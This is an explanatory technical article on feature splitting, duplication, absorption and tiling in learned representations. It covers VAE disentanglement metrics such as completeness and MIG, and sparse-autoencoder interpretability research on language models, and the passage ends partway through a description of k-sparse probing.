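# Feature splitting and feature duplication: when one underlying factor is spread across several units of a learned representation

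## Factors, units and the ways they can fail to match

Feature splitting and feature duplication are two ways a machine-learning model can spread one property of its data over several parts of its internal representation. Both are studied in representation learning, which examines how models turn raw input into numbers they can compute with, and in interpretability, which tries to work out what those numbers mean. Researchers first encountered the problem in models that learn to describe images with a few variables. They now encounter it mostly in sparse autoencoders, which they use to break the activity of language models into simpler parts.

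A factor is an underlying variable that generates or describes the data, such as the colour of an object or the first letter of a word. A unit is one coordinate of a representation, a number that the model computes for each input. A unit "fires", or is active, on an input when its number is not zero. Representations are easiest to read when each factor has one unit to itself. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe this ideal as a disentangled representation, in which a single unit responds to changes in a single factor and stays relatively steady when other factors change.

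The table below lists four factors of text and four imaginary units of a language model. A mark means that the unit responds to the factor.

| Factor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is French | ● | | | |
| The text is Korean | | ● | | |
| The text is an HTTP request | | ● | | |
| The word starts with S | | | ● | ● |

French text and unit 1 match one to one. Unit 2 has two marks in its column because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so its firing alone doesn't show which of them is present. The last row shows the opposite problem, with one factor spread across units 3 and 4. Each of these units may have a clear meaning, but a reader who finds unit 3 and labels it "starts with S" may never look for unit 4.

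Polysemanticity is the better known problem. In the vision network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Much of the spreading appears in the tools that researchers built to counter polysemanticity.

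### Directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons form a vector in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. A property may correspond to a direction that doesn't line up with any axis, such as one that combines a little of one neuron with a lot of another.

The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, on which features are directions. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whereas a factor belongs to the data. If feature 1 has direction w₁ and value f₁ on some input, and so on for the rest, the activation vector is approximately

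f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". There is still no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the last and concedes that it is slightly circular. The definition matters because we can call a split an error only after deciding what the network's features were.

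In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. If the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are seldom active together and the interference stays small.

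*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. Two features are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of each other, and the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both. The first feature is read as present when h is positive, and the second when h is negative. This readout errs only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. The readout depends on a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. The best purely linear readout recovers only half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

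Networks can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

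Individual neurons are therefore a poor guide to a network's features. In a layer with more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Other parts of a network, such as word embeddings, have no special axes. One could rotate all the activations in a word embedding and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates entirely without changing what the model computes.

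Removing superposition would not be enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons either. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other still produce polysemantic neurons if they sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found a further reason when they trained networks in which very few neurons could be active at once. Suppose a single on-or-off neuron helps predict the next word, and the input always has exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, even though the neuron is now ambiguous. After such results, they left the network as it was and searched its activations for better directions after training.

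### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so f is a list of non-negative numbers. The second line is the linear decoder. Written out, it is x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of D. Each entry of f, together with its row of E and its column of D, makes up one latent. The encoder half determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder half is the direction it adds. The columns form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. For a layer of 512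 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072.

Many papers call the latents themselves "features". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent, which is a learned component, from a feature, which is a property of the model that the latent may or may not capture. Without that distinction, it would be hard to say that a latent had failed to match a feature.

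Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those whose activations have a smaller sum.

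Researchers usually want to keep the L0, the number of latents active on an input, low. Finding the solution with the smallest L0 is computationally intractable in general, so L1 is used as a tractable substitute, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, calls a "convex relaxation". L1 also causes shrinkage, meaning that a latent's activation is too small even when its direction is right. If an input consists of one latent's direction at strength a, and the latent's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2 (as long as a exceeds λ/2).

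Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided shrinkage with a different encoder, TopK. It keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so the L0 is k and the loss needs only the reconstruction error. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. In very wide dictionaries, many latents stop firing altogether. Up to 90 per cent stopped firing without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in their largest model with countermeasures. JumpReLU, another common design, gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero.

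SAEs with an L1 penalty normally fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Without this constraint, the model could halve a latent's share of the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling that latent's column of D and halving its activation.

Unit length also makes directions easy to compare. The cosine similarity of two directions of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between random directions in 512 dimensions its typical size is only about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than random directions would typically give. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used cosine similarity to find latents for the first letters of words. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on labelled activations,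 then took the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. The same formula applied to two latents' firing strengths over many inputs measures how much they fire together.

The encoder and decoder directions of a latent can be rather different. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. The encoder has to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder only has to reconstruct it. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose decoder directions were close together but whose encoder directions were further apart. A latent can therefore add exactly the right direction but activate on the wrong set of inputs.

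### Variational autoencoders

The older literature on disentanglement mostly studies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder maps an input, such as an image, to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a small number of latent dimensions. The model draws a value for each dimension from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder reconstructs the input from these values. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each dimension, which measures how far its distribution is from the standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A dimension that always outputs the standard normal incurs no penalty but carries no information about the input, so a dimension must incur some penalty to carry information. The β-VAE multiplies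 the penalty by a number β, usually above 1, to penalize this information more heavily.

These models can also spread one factor across several latent dimensions. Burgess and colleagues trained on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE used four latent dimensions for the two positions, and small steps along them sometimes made the dot jump. With β at 150, the model used two dimensions and the dot moved smoothly. The extra dimensions seem unnecessary there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* that in other data a single independent meaning may itself have several dimensions, in which case it would be correct for a model to use more than one latent dimension for it.

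### Splitting, duplication, absorption and tiling

Suppose a language model represents whether a word starts with S, and an ideal SAE would give this factor one latent. Trained SAEs can depart from this ideal in several ways, and a factor such as an angle makes one more possible.

- In splitting, several latents divide the factor among them and each fires on part of the cases, for example one on words with a capital S and another on words with a small s.
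- In duplication, two or more latents carry the same information on the same cases, so that both fire on every word that starts with S.
- In absorption, the general "starts with S" latent stays silent on some of its cases because a more specific latent, such as one for the word "short", carries its direction there.
- In tiling, several latents each cover one region of a factor that has more than one dimension or a curved shape, as when one latent fires for angles near 0 degrees, the next for angles near 30, and so on round the circle.

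For the letter, the difference shows in which latents supply the "starts with S" direction on each word:

| Word | Ideal | Splitting | Duplication | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | A | A | A and B | A |
| sand | A | B | A and B | A |
| short | A | B | A and B | B, the latent for "short" |

Reconstruction can be equally good in every column. Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised model of a split that illustrates this. A single latent has activation z, which varies with the input. In a second dictionary, several latents share its direction, and each has activation z on its own portion of the inputs and zero elsewhere. The portions never overlap and together cover every input, so the sum is unchanged. A duplicated pair could also preserve the sum if each latent had activation z/2 on every input. Decoder directions alone would not distinguish the split from the duplication, since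 all the cosines are 1, but the firing patterns would, because the pieces of the split never fire together and the duplicates always do.

Authors draw these distinctions differently. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term "feature absorption", regard it as a problematic variant of splitting. They consider an ordinary split fairly harmless when its pieces are easy to find, like the separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L that they found in one SAE. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against both problems, describes splitting as the spread of one feature over redundant latents, a definition that includes much of what others would call duplication. It places splitting and absorption on one scale, according to how much of the feature's direction a second latent shares. That scale suits a penalty on shared directions, but it doesn't show which cases a latent misses, which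 is what matters most to someone using the latent as a detector.

Unlike the other outcomes, tiling arises from the shape of the factor. An angle returns to its start after a full turn, but a latent's activation only grows or shrinks along one direction, so a single latent cannot track the angle all the way round. Several latents have to share it, and training can spread it over more of them than the geometry requires. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle could lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with more latents that each fired more rarely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) separates two forms of tiling. In "shattering", the latents cut the shape into nearly separate pieces, much as in a split. In "dilution", many latents overlap at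 each point and no small group accounts for the whole shape, which is closer to duplication. Firing patterns alone therefore cannot identify tiling, and an interpreter also has to know something about the shape of the factor.

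## Completeness: whether a factor should have one dimension to itself

In 2018, two pairs of researchers independently divided the ideal of one unit per factor into three properties. Eastwood and Williams, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, called them modularity, compactness and explicitness.

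- A representation is modular, or disentangled in the narrow sense, if each unit carries information about at most one factor.
- It is complete, or compact, if a single unit captures each factor. Ridgeway and Mozer's version is looser and allows a few units.
- It is informative, or explicit, if the units reveal each factor's value. Ridgeway and Mozer also require a simple readout, such as a linear one.

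Splitting and duplication are failures of completeness. They can occur in a representation that is otherwise perfect, because the properties don't imply one another. Suppose images vary in colour x and shape y, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Each of the three representations in the table has only one of the properties.

| Units | Modular | Complete | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy readings of x and two of y | Yes | No | No |
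| x + y, and a unit that never changes | No | Yes | No |
| x + y, and x − y | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, one unit holds all the information the representation has about either factor, but when the sum is 0, it doesn't show which of x and y is positive. In the bottom row, adding the units gives 2x and subtracting them gives 2y, so no information is lost. But both units mix the factors, and you need both units to recover either factor. Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen small representations to make the same point, including, for each property, at least one that has only that property.

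Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement* that when a representation has exactly as many units as factors and represents every factor, perfect modularity guarantees perfect completeness. A modular representation can spread a factor across several units only if its units outnumber the factors it represents, as they usually do in a wide sparse autoencoder.

### Scoring completeness

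Eastwood and Williams's score requires data with known factors. They train a regressor to predict each factor from all D units and measure how important each unit is to the prediction. The regressor can be a lasso, a linear model with an L1 penalty, in which case a unit's importance is the size of its weight. It can also be a random forest, an average of many decision trees, in which case the importance is how often the trees split on that unit. Dividing a factor's importances by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which sum to one. The completeness of the factor is one minus the entropy of these shares, with the logarithm in base D:

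C = 1 + p₁ log_D p₁ + p₂ log_D p₂ + …

The score is 1 if a single unit has all the importance and 0 if all D units have equal importance. The modularity score applies the same formula to one unit's importances for the different factors, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness is the regressor's prediction error.

If 2 of 10 units share a factor equally, the entropy is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, and the completeness is about 0.70. If 5 units share it equally, the completeness is about 0.30. In a representation with D units, D^(1−C) equally important units would produce a completeness of C.

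Completeness scores are not comparable between representations of different widths. A factor spread equally across two units scores 0 in a representation with two units, 0.70 in one with ten, and 0.94 in one with 131,072, the width of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained. At that width, a factor spread equally across sixteen units would still score 0.76.

Eastwood and Williams tested the score on computer-generated images of a teapot that varied in azimuth (its angle of rotation), elevation, and amounts of red, green and blue. Each model had ten units. With random-forest importances, a β-VAE with β = 6 scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on the three colours but only 0.28 on azimuth, which corresponds to about five equally important units. An angle needs two coordinates, so even an ideal representation would score about 0.70 on azimuth. A standard VAE scored 0.44, so the β-VAE's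 stronger penalty didn't concentrate the angle in fewer units.

A completeness score can fail to detect that a factor is spread across several units, depending on the regressor used to compute it. Carbonneau and colleagues built representations with eight units that were exact copies of the factors, either two copies of each of four factors or four copies of each of two. The random forest gave completeness scores of 0.7 and 0.4, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula gives when the copies share importance equally. The lasso gave a perfect 1.0 in both cases, because its L1 penalty favours predicting from one copy and ignoring the others.

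### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG) avoids the regressor. Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's value reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, let I₁ and I₂ be the highest and second-highest mutual information that any unit has with it, and let H be the factor's entropy, its total uncertainty. The score is

MIG = (I₁ − I₂) / H

averaged over the factors. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced the measure, uses the gap instead of I₁ alone because several units can each have high mutual information with one factor.

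The factor shared equally by 2 of 10 units scores 0, since I₁ and I₂ are equal. A factor shared equally by five units also scores 0, because the formula uses only the top two. So does a factor that no unit represents. A low MIG therefore means that no unit stands out, but it doesn't indicate how many units carry the factor, or whether any do. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) replaces the second-highest value with the root mean square of all the values except the highest. By that formula, a factor with two exact copies among ten units scores 0.67, and one with five scores 0.33.

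MIG also doesn't penalize a unit for carrying several factors. *FAVAE* (2019), a study of disentanglement in sequences, found that a large β could gather all the factors into a single unit and produce a high MIG, and excluded such cases by hand. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (Li, Murkute and colleagues, 2020) proposed MIG-sup to catch them. For each unit, MIG-sup subtracts the second-highest normalized mutual information with any factor from the highest, then averages the results over the units that carry meaningful information. A one-to-one representation scores 1 on both measures. Two exact copies of every factor score 0 on MIG and 1 on MIG-sup, whereas a unit that mixes two factors lowers MIG-sup. Carbonneau and colleagues object that no objective threshold determines which units count as meaningful, and that the choice can change the score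 considerably.

### Copies and pieces

Li and colleagues give an example from 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated images of an object in a room. They varied one unit of a trained model at a time and looked at the images it produced. Two units changed the floor colour, two others the wall colour, and two more the object colour. MIG was 0.13 and MIG-sup was 0.42. MIG-sup was well short of 1 partly because some colour units also affected shape or size. The images and scores don't show whether the two units in each pair were copies or covered different colours.

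In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained VAEs on 3D Shapes with extra penalties meant to make the units statistically independent. They found that several independent units could still represent one factor, which they call "factor disintegration". In their example, several units each control part of the range of the wall's hue, even though hue is a single number.

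In the model they measured, the object's hue was spread across units. The best straight-line fit from one unit explained 23 per cent of the variance in hue, and the fit from another explained 17 per cent. The correlation between the two units was only 0.017. A measure called SAP uses the gap between the two fits in place of MIG's information gap. That gap was 0.06 for hue and 0.97 for orientation, which had one unit to itself.

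Copies vary together, so two independent units cannot be copies. Factor disintegration is therefore a form of splitting, even though neither completeness nor MIG distinguishes it from duplication. Two tests in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) do distinguish them. One measures how well the single unit matched to a factor predicts it, and the other measures how much accuracy a classifier loses without that unit. The table gives all four measures for a factor with four equally common values in a representation with ten units. In the bottom row, one unit shows whether the value is in the lower or upper half, and the other shows whether it is odd or even.

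| Carriers of the factor | Completeness | MIG | Accuracy from one carrier | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1.00 | 1 | 100% | 75 points |
| Two copies | 0.70 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Five copies | 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Two independent pieces | 0.70 | 0 | 50% | 50 points |

Trained models fall between these cases. For a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, Mahon and colleagues found that a small neural network given all the units predicted the factors with an average accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Using only the unit matched to each factor gave 19.9 per cent after a correction for guessing, and removing that unit lowered accuracy by only 8 points. Most of the information about a factor was therefore outside its matched unit.

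### Why the variational penalty disfavours copies

It may seem odd that VAEs spread factors at all, since their training penalty makes copies expensive. A calculation for one Gaussian factor shows by how much. Suppose a unit's mean μ follows the factor and its noise has a fixed variance σ². Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the mean divided by σ², and scale the unit so that its total variance is 1. The average of μ² is then 1 − σ². Putting this into the VAE penalty, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), leaves −½ ln σ². Since 1/σ² = 1 + s, the cost of one unit is

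½ ln(1 + s)

Now replace it with two copies that have independent noise. Averaging two such readings halves the noise variance, so each copy needs a ratio of only s/2 to give the decoder the same precision. The two together cost

2 × ½ ln(1 + s/2) = ln(1 + s/2)

At s = 8, the penalty is 1.10 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for one unit and 1.61 nats for two copies. The penalty for two copies is larger at every s above zero, because (1 + s/2)² = 1 + s + s²/4, which is larger than 1 + s. The difference at s = 8, about 0.51 nats, equals the information that the two units share, which the penalty counts twice. A β-VAE multiplies that difference by β.

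### Why spreading still occurs

The calculation applies to copies of a factor, but not to pieces of one. A factor with four equally common values contains ln 4 nats of information. Two independent units that each encode half of that information carry ln 2 nats each, which adds up to the same amount. The pieces share no information, so the penalty counts nothing twice. An additional penalty on dependence between units, like the one Cheng and colleagues used, discourages duplication but not this kind of splitting.

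A faint second copy also adds little to the loss, only about s²/8 when s is small. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which one unit's mean is always a tenth of another's and its noise variance is a hundred times larger. By the formula above, the faint unit adds about 0.005 nats, so removing it would hardly lower the loss. The two units' sampled values are almost independent, but their means, which researchers usually use as the representation, are perfectly correlated.

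MIG depends on the same choice. The faint copy would count as a full carrier if MIG were calculated from the means, giving the factor a score of 0, but it would barely affect the score if MIG were calculated from the noisy values. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), which still uses MIG to compare VAEs, reports both versions but puts the one based on means in its main results because that version shows more clearly what each unit encodes.

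Some mixing also goes unpenalized. If two Gaussian factors have equal signal-to-noise ratios, rotating them by 45 degrees spreads each over two units but leaves the total penalty unchanged. Eastwood and Williams note that such factors can be recovered only up to a rotation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a more general impossibility result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

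Some spreading probably reflects the shape of the factor. Hue is circular, and Carbonneau and colleagues list colour, along with angle, among the concepts that two or three dimensions represent best. The colour pairs in 3D Shapes may therefore be less wasteful than they look. The teapot results fit this explanation, since amounts of red, green and blue aren't circular and each had nearly one unit to itself.

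Raising β does not always work. It worked for Burgess and colleagues' moving dot, but when Ridgeway and Mozer raised β on images of video-game characters, modularity improved and explicitness fell. A penalty strong enough to remove surplus units can also remove information about the factors.

### The dispute over one-to-one codes

Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a disentangled representation should be modular and explicit but need not be compact. They accept that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret. Their case against enforcing it has two premises:

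1. Some factors have a structure that a single number distorts, such as the orientation of an object.
2. Redundancy makes training easier. A network that must find a minimal code has few solutions available and may get stuck in a poor one, whereas a network with spare units can reach any of many equivalent solutions.

The premise about structure is sound, but it justifies only as many units as the structure requires. The β-VAE used the equivalent of five for an angle. The premise about training is plausible, but Ridgeway and Mozer only argue for it, and their experiments measure only modularity and explicitness. Even if true, it justifies redundancy during training, but not necessarily in the finished representation.

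Their sixteen examples suggest another reason to allow a factor to spread across units. If one unit encodes a factor's four values in a row, no single threshold separates either middle value from the other three. If two units encode them as the corners of a square, a straight line can separate each value from the rest. Completeness can thus conflict with an easy readout even when the factor isn't circular.

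Carbonneau and colleagues also object that completeness is meaningful only for factors that are truly one-dimensional, which are hard to identify in real data. A speaker's identity, for example, combines pitch, speech rate and many other attributes that even experts cannot list. They conclude that modularity matters more than completeness in practice.

Mahon and colleagues defend the stricter ideal of one unit per factor. Their argument runs as follows:

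1. A main benefit of disentanglement is that people can find the units for a factor and understand what each unit means.
2. If any set of units may represent a factor, finding the right one means checking all subsets of units, and there are exponentially many.
3. Knowing what a set of units represents may still leave the meaning of each unit unclear.
4. The usual metrics and the practice of varying one unit at a time already assume one unit per factor.

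The strength of the argument from subsets depends on how the factor is spread. Ten units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but finding copies takes only ten tests, because each copy predicts the factor by itself. Pieces that each carry some information can also be found one at a time. The search becomes exponential when the units are informative only in combination. Mahon and colleagues give the example of a factor that is 1 exactly when two binary units differ. Neither unit alone carries any information about the factor, so testing units separately would miss both. Someone with labelled examples could train a classifier on all the units to find out whether the information is present, but would still have to work out which units carry it.

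*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) offers a partial compromise by adding up the importances within predefined groups of units before computing completeness. A factor confined to one group then counts as complete, however many of the group's units it uses. This suits models that assign a block of units to each object in a scene, but it is less useful when nobody knows the groups in advance.

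Mahon and colleagues withheld every image with a particular combination of shape and size, trained models on the rest, and tested whether a classifier could identify the withheld combination from the models' units. On 3D Shapes, accuracy correlated more strongly with completeness (0.82) than with modularity (0.47), which counts against the claim that modularity matters more. Across all three datasets, however, the correlations were 0.41 for completeness and 0.46 for modularity. Accuracy on the other two datasets was mostly close to chance, and correlations across a handful of models cannot show that completeness caused the better results.

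Mahon and colleagues also concede that their ideal has a drawback. If one unit holds everything about a factor, losing that unit means losing the factor, whereas a representation with copies keeps working. Tolerance to damage was one of the original arguments for distributing information over many units, and it conflicts directly with completeness.

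## Splitting as a dictionary grows

The term "feature splitting" dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all trained on the same 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They found many clusters of latents with related meanings and similar decoder directions, and the clusters grew with the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

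### Base64, the letter P and mathematical prose

In the smallest dictionary, the base64 latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often several characters long, that a language model reads and predicts.) In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents covered roughly the same tokens between them:

- One fires mostly on letters.
- One fires mostly on digits.
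- One fires on strings that decode to ordinary text in ASCII, a standard code for letters, digits and punctuation. The researchers saw no rule in its firing until they noticed its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings on which each latent fired most strongly, and only this latent's strings contained readable text.

In a one-layer model, each latent's effect on the chance of every possible next token is easy to estimate. The letter and digit latents favour largely the same tokens, but the digit latent favours digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and would make "89" a single token rather than two. A token of digits is therefore followed by something other than a digit, even in a random string. The distinction helps the model predict the next token, although it comes from the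 tokeniser and not from base64 itself.

Narrow dictionaries contained many latents that fired on every occurrence of one token, such as the " P" that begins "Pattern" when the tokeniser cuts the word in two. These latents looked like a bug at first, because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without this layer and so gains nothing by using it to detect a single token. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many " P" latents, which the narrow dictionary had combined into one. Each fired in different contexts and supported different continuations.

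For mathematical and scientific prose, they traced how latents at one width related to latents at the next. They computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activations on the tokens where the first fired, then on the tokens where the second fired, and linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4. Taking the higher value lets a narrow latent match a broad one that also fires on many other tokens.

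One latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of next words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest dictionary has more specialised versions of this latent. One for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra does so for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The larger dictionaries also have separate latents for "the" and "a", which tend to precede slightly different nouns.

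Latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so a fine latent did not always have a single parent and the links did not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which narrower dictionaries only summarise. On this view, the latents that a feature splits into have similar directions because they have similar effects. For instance, several latents that fire on full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter.

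### Refinement and fragmentation

A split is a refinement if the parts differ in meaning or in their effect on the model's predictions, and a fragmentation if they don't. Fragmentation gives an interpreter more latents to read but no more information. The base64, " P" and mathematics latents are refinements, since their parts support different next tokens or respond to recognisably different text.

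Any conclusion that a feature has fragmented is provisional, because the interpreter may have missed a difference between the latents. For example, the ASCII latent would have looked like a fragment to anyone who hadn't decoded the strings it fires on.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear refinement in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the model's earliest layer, the encoder directions of two latents aligned with a probe for "starts with L". One latent fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case l, and the other on tokens that begin with a capital L. Someone studying capitalisation would want this split, though a single latent might be preferable for studying spelling.

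GPT-2 small, an older and smaller language model, provides an example of apparent fragmentation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The name that appears only once can be the first or second name in the sentence, and they call this attribute the position. They trained SAEs on activations from such sentences, at an attention head that helps copy the correct name into the answer. Two latents, one for each order, could have represented the position, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more. Each of these fired on a small set of sentences with the same order, and the sets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning.

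A dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built from labels suggests that the model doesn't need so many pieces. It has one vector for each order, calculated as the average activation over sentences with that order minus the average over all sentences. When they swapped one vector for the other, the model gave the same answer as when they substituted activations from a sentence with the opposite order more than 80 per cent of the time. With the SAEs, they had to change more latents to edit the order.

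However, SAEs that started from different random seeds, or trained on different sentences, produced position latents that resembled one another more than chance would predict, so the latents may follow some regularity that nobody has named. Makelov and colleagues also caution that the best sparse description of the model might not treat position as one binary attribute. But they built a toy example with only two clusters of points, in which a large random dictionary achieved a lower training loss than an ideal dictionary with two latents. An SAE can therefore lower its training loss by using extra latents even when there is nothing further to distinguish.

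Some latents don't split at all. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector for a whole abstract. They compared SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and matched each latent in a larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. Three topics gave quite different results:

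- "O-type stars", a class of very hot stars, had exactly one latent at every width. The cosine similarities between these latents were all above 0.98.
- "Periodicity" split in the expected way. A general latent appeared at all three widths, and narrower latents joined it as the dictionary grew. One for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of active galaxy, appeared only in the largest SAE.
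- "Luminous Blue Variables", a type of star, only seemed to split. In the largest SAE, latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models and Lyman Break Galaxies also had the star latent as their nearest match. The three topics have little in common except their abbreviations, LBV, LTB and LBG.

Every latent has a nearest match, even if the match is poor, so this method can make a newly discovered topic look like a piece of an old one. O'Neill and colleagues regard the two extra latents in the last example as new. An increase in the number of latents is therefore weak evidence of splitting unless someone also checks what the new ones represent.

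They trace splitting across SAEs, and use "feature family" for a group of latents within one SAE. A family has a general parent latent and several specific children that fire alongside it. To find families, they counted how often each pair of latents fired together, kept the strongest links, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. In the astronomy SAEs, a typical family had six or seven members, and children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, depending on the SAE. In SAEs trained on machine-learning abstracts the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so those families were much less clearly hierarchical.

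When a family has a reliable parent, an interpreter avoids the main problem with splitting, because the parent still covers the general topic and the children add detail. The three base64 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had no such parent, so an interpreter who wanted to detect base64 had to find all of them.

### Detecting a split with k-sparse probing

These examples depended on people reading what made each latent fire. For factors with labelled examples, Chanin and colleagues counted the pieces automatically with k-sparse probing, which tests how well a small number k of latents can predict a factor together. For a first letter, the procedure is as follows:

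1. Record the activations of all the latents on labelled tokens, and set aside a fifth of the tokens for testing.
2. Train a linear probe with an L1 penalty to predict whether a token starts with the letter. Rank the latents by the size of their weights in this probe.
3. Train an ordinary probe on the highest-ranked latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to fifteen. Calculate the F1 score of each probe on the test tokens.
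4. Count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged tokens that really start with the letter, with recall R, the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

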